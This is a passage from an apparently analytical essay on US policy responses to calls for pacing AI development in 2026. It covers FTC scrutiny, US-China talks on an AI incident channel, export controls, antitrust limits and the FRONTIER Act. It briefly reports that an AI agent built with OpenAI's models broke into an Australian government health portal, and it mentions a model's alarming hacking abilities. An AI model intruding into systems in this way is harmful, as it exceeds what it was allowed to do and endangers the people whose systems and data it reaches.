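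Other parts of the government responded to the incidents through existing law. Baker Botts links the wave of security breaches to an investigation of AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, but the link is uncertain because Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep competitors out. Critics of the extinction statement gave a similar warning in 2023.

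Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump created on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report would be an obvious place for an official answer on pacing tools. By early December the administration had apparently not given one.

### The dialogue with China

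On 25 September 2026, two months after the employees called for an international effort in their statement, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The history of the talks suggests that the statement did not bring about this agreement, despite the timing.

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea of an emergency channel to a 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping. Officials from the two countries held talks in Switzerland in 2024, where the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and preferred to complain about US export controls. That November, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Trump's officials showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of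 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. American officials were openly discussing a channel by May, more than two months before the employees published anything.

The July attack then gave the channel a practical purpose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that an agent built with OpenAI's models had by then also entered an Australian government health portal. If an agent from the US or China did the same to the other country, its government would want to be able to tell the other that it was not an attack. Triolo thought both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each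 other.

The agreement was short. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and neither mentions pacing. Before the next round, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Nobody had publicly defined an "incident" or announced who would answer the hotline.

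Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement includes that agreement. The reports from Shenzhen describe the presidents' conversation but no separate session of the new dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place in any other form.

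At the same summit Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he also called it something "we have to watch". He seems willing to discuss accidents but not limits, and the employees asked for limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

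The dialogue could still help indirectly. Officials who have agreed on what counts as a serious incident and know whom to call would find it easier to negotiate a more difficult agreement later. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation. The employees therefore have reason to welcome the talks, but they shouldn't take credit for them.

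### Grants, export controls and competitors abroad

In 2014 the US government could halt much of the disputed virology research by withholding grants, without a new law or foreign agreement. It cannot halt privately funded AI development this way.

The government has other powers. In the summer of 2026, it used export controls to keep two Anthropic models from their users. That was a stronger intervention than most people would have thought possible in 2023, but it applied only to the release of models, while the employees were worried about AI systems that do research inside the companies. A developer barred from selling a model can still use it to help build the next one, and limits on release could even free up computing power for that work. To pace automated research, a government would have to know what is happening inside the laboratories before a model is ready to sell.

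The Trump administration used grants to discourage AI regulation. Its order of December 2025 made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal programme that funds broadband. This put financial pressure on governments trying to regulate AI, unlike the funding pause of 2014, which put pressure on the people doing risky research.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle for commercial rivals, one that the influenza researchers did not face when they agreed to stop their experiments in 2012. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may cause similar trouble. This makes the employees' decision to address the government easier to understand, because a legally required slowdown would be much safer for the companies than one they arranged among themselves.

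Trump has most often cited competition with China as his reason for refusing to slow down. That argument had less force in virology, where a country that stopped mainly lost some scientific papers. In AI, officials fear losing military and economic power. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and could otherwise steal the models themselves. This is plausible while China is behind, but less so the closer it gets to the lead. Lifland and colleagues call their own proposals tentative.

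Control over advanced chips is the most powerful American tool for slowing China, but it makes cooperation harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some of those chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". An agreement to slow down together would require each side to believe that the other was complying, and the chip restrictions give Beijing a reason to doubt American motives. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence and a signer of the employees' statement, wrote that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing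 it badly "can make things worse".

Legislation would at least bind every developer in the United States. The FRONTIER Act applies to any company that trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, whoever pays for it, and covers transparency, audits and incident reporting. As first written, it would also have prevented states from adding their own obligations in those areas. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, announced after the midterms that stronger state laws would survive. The bill would give officials much of the information they need to pace AI development, but not the authority to do so.
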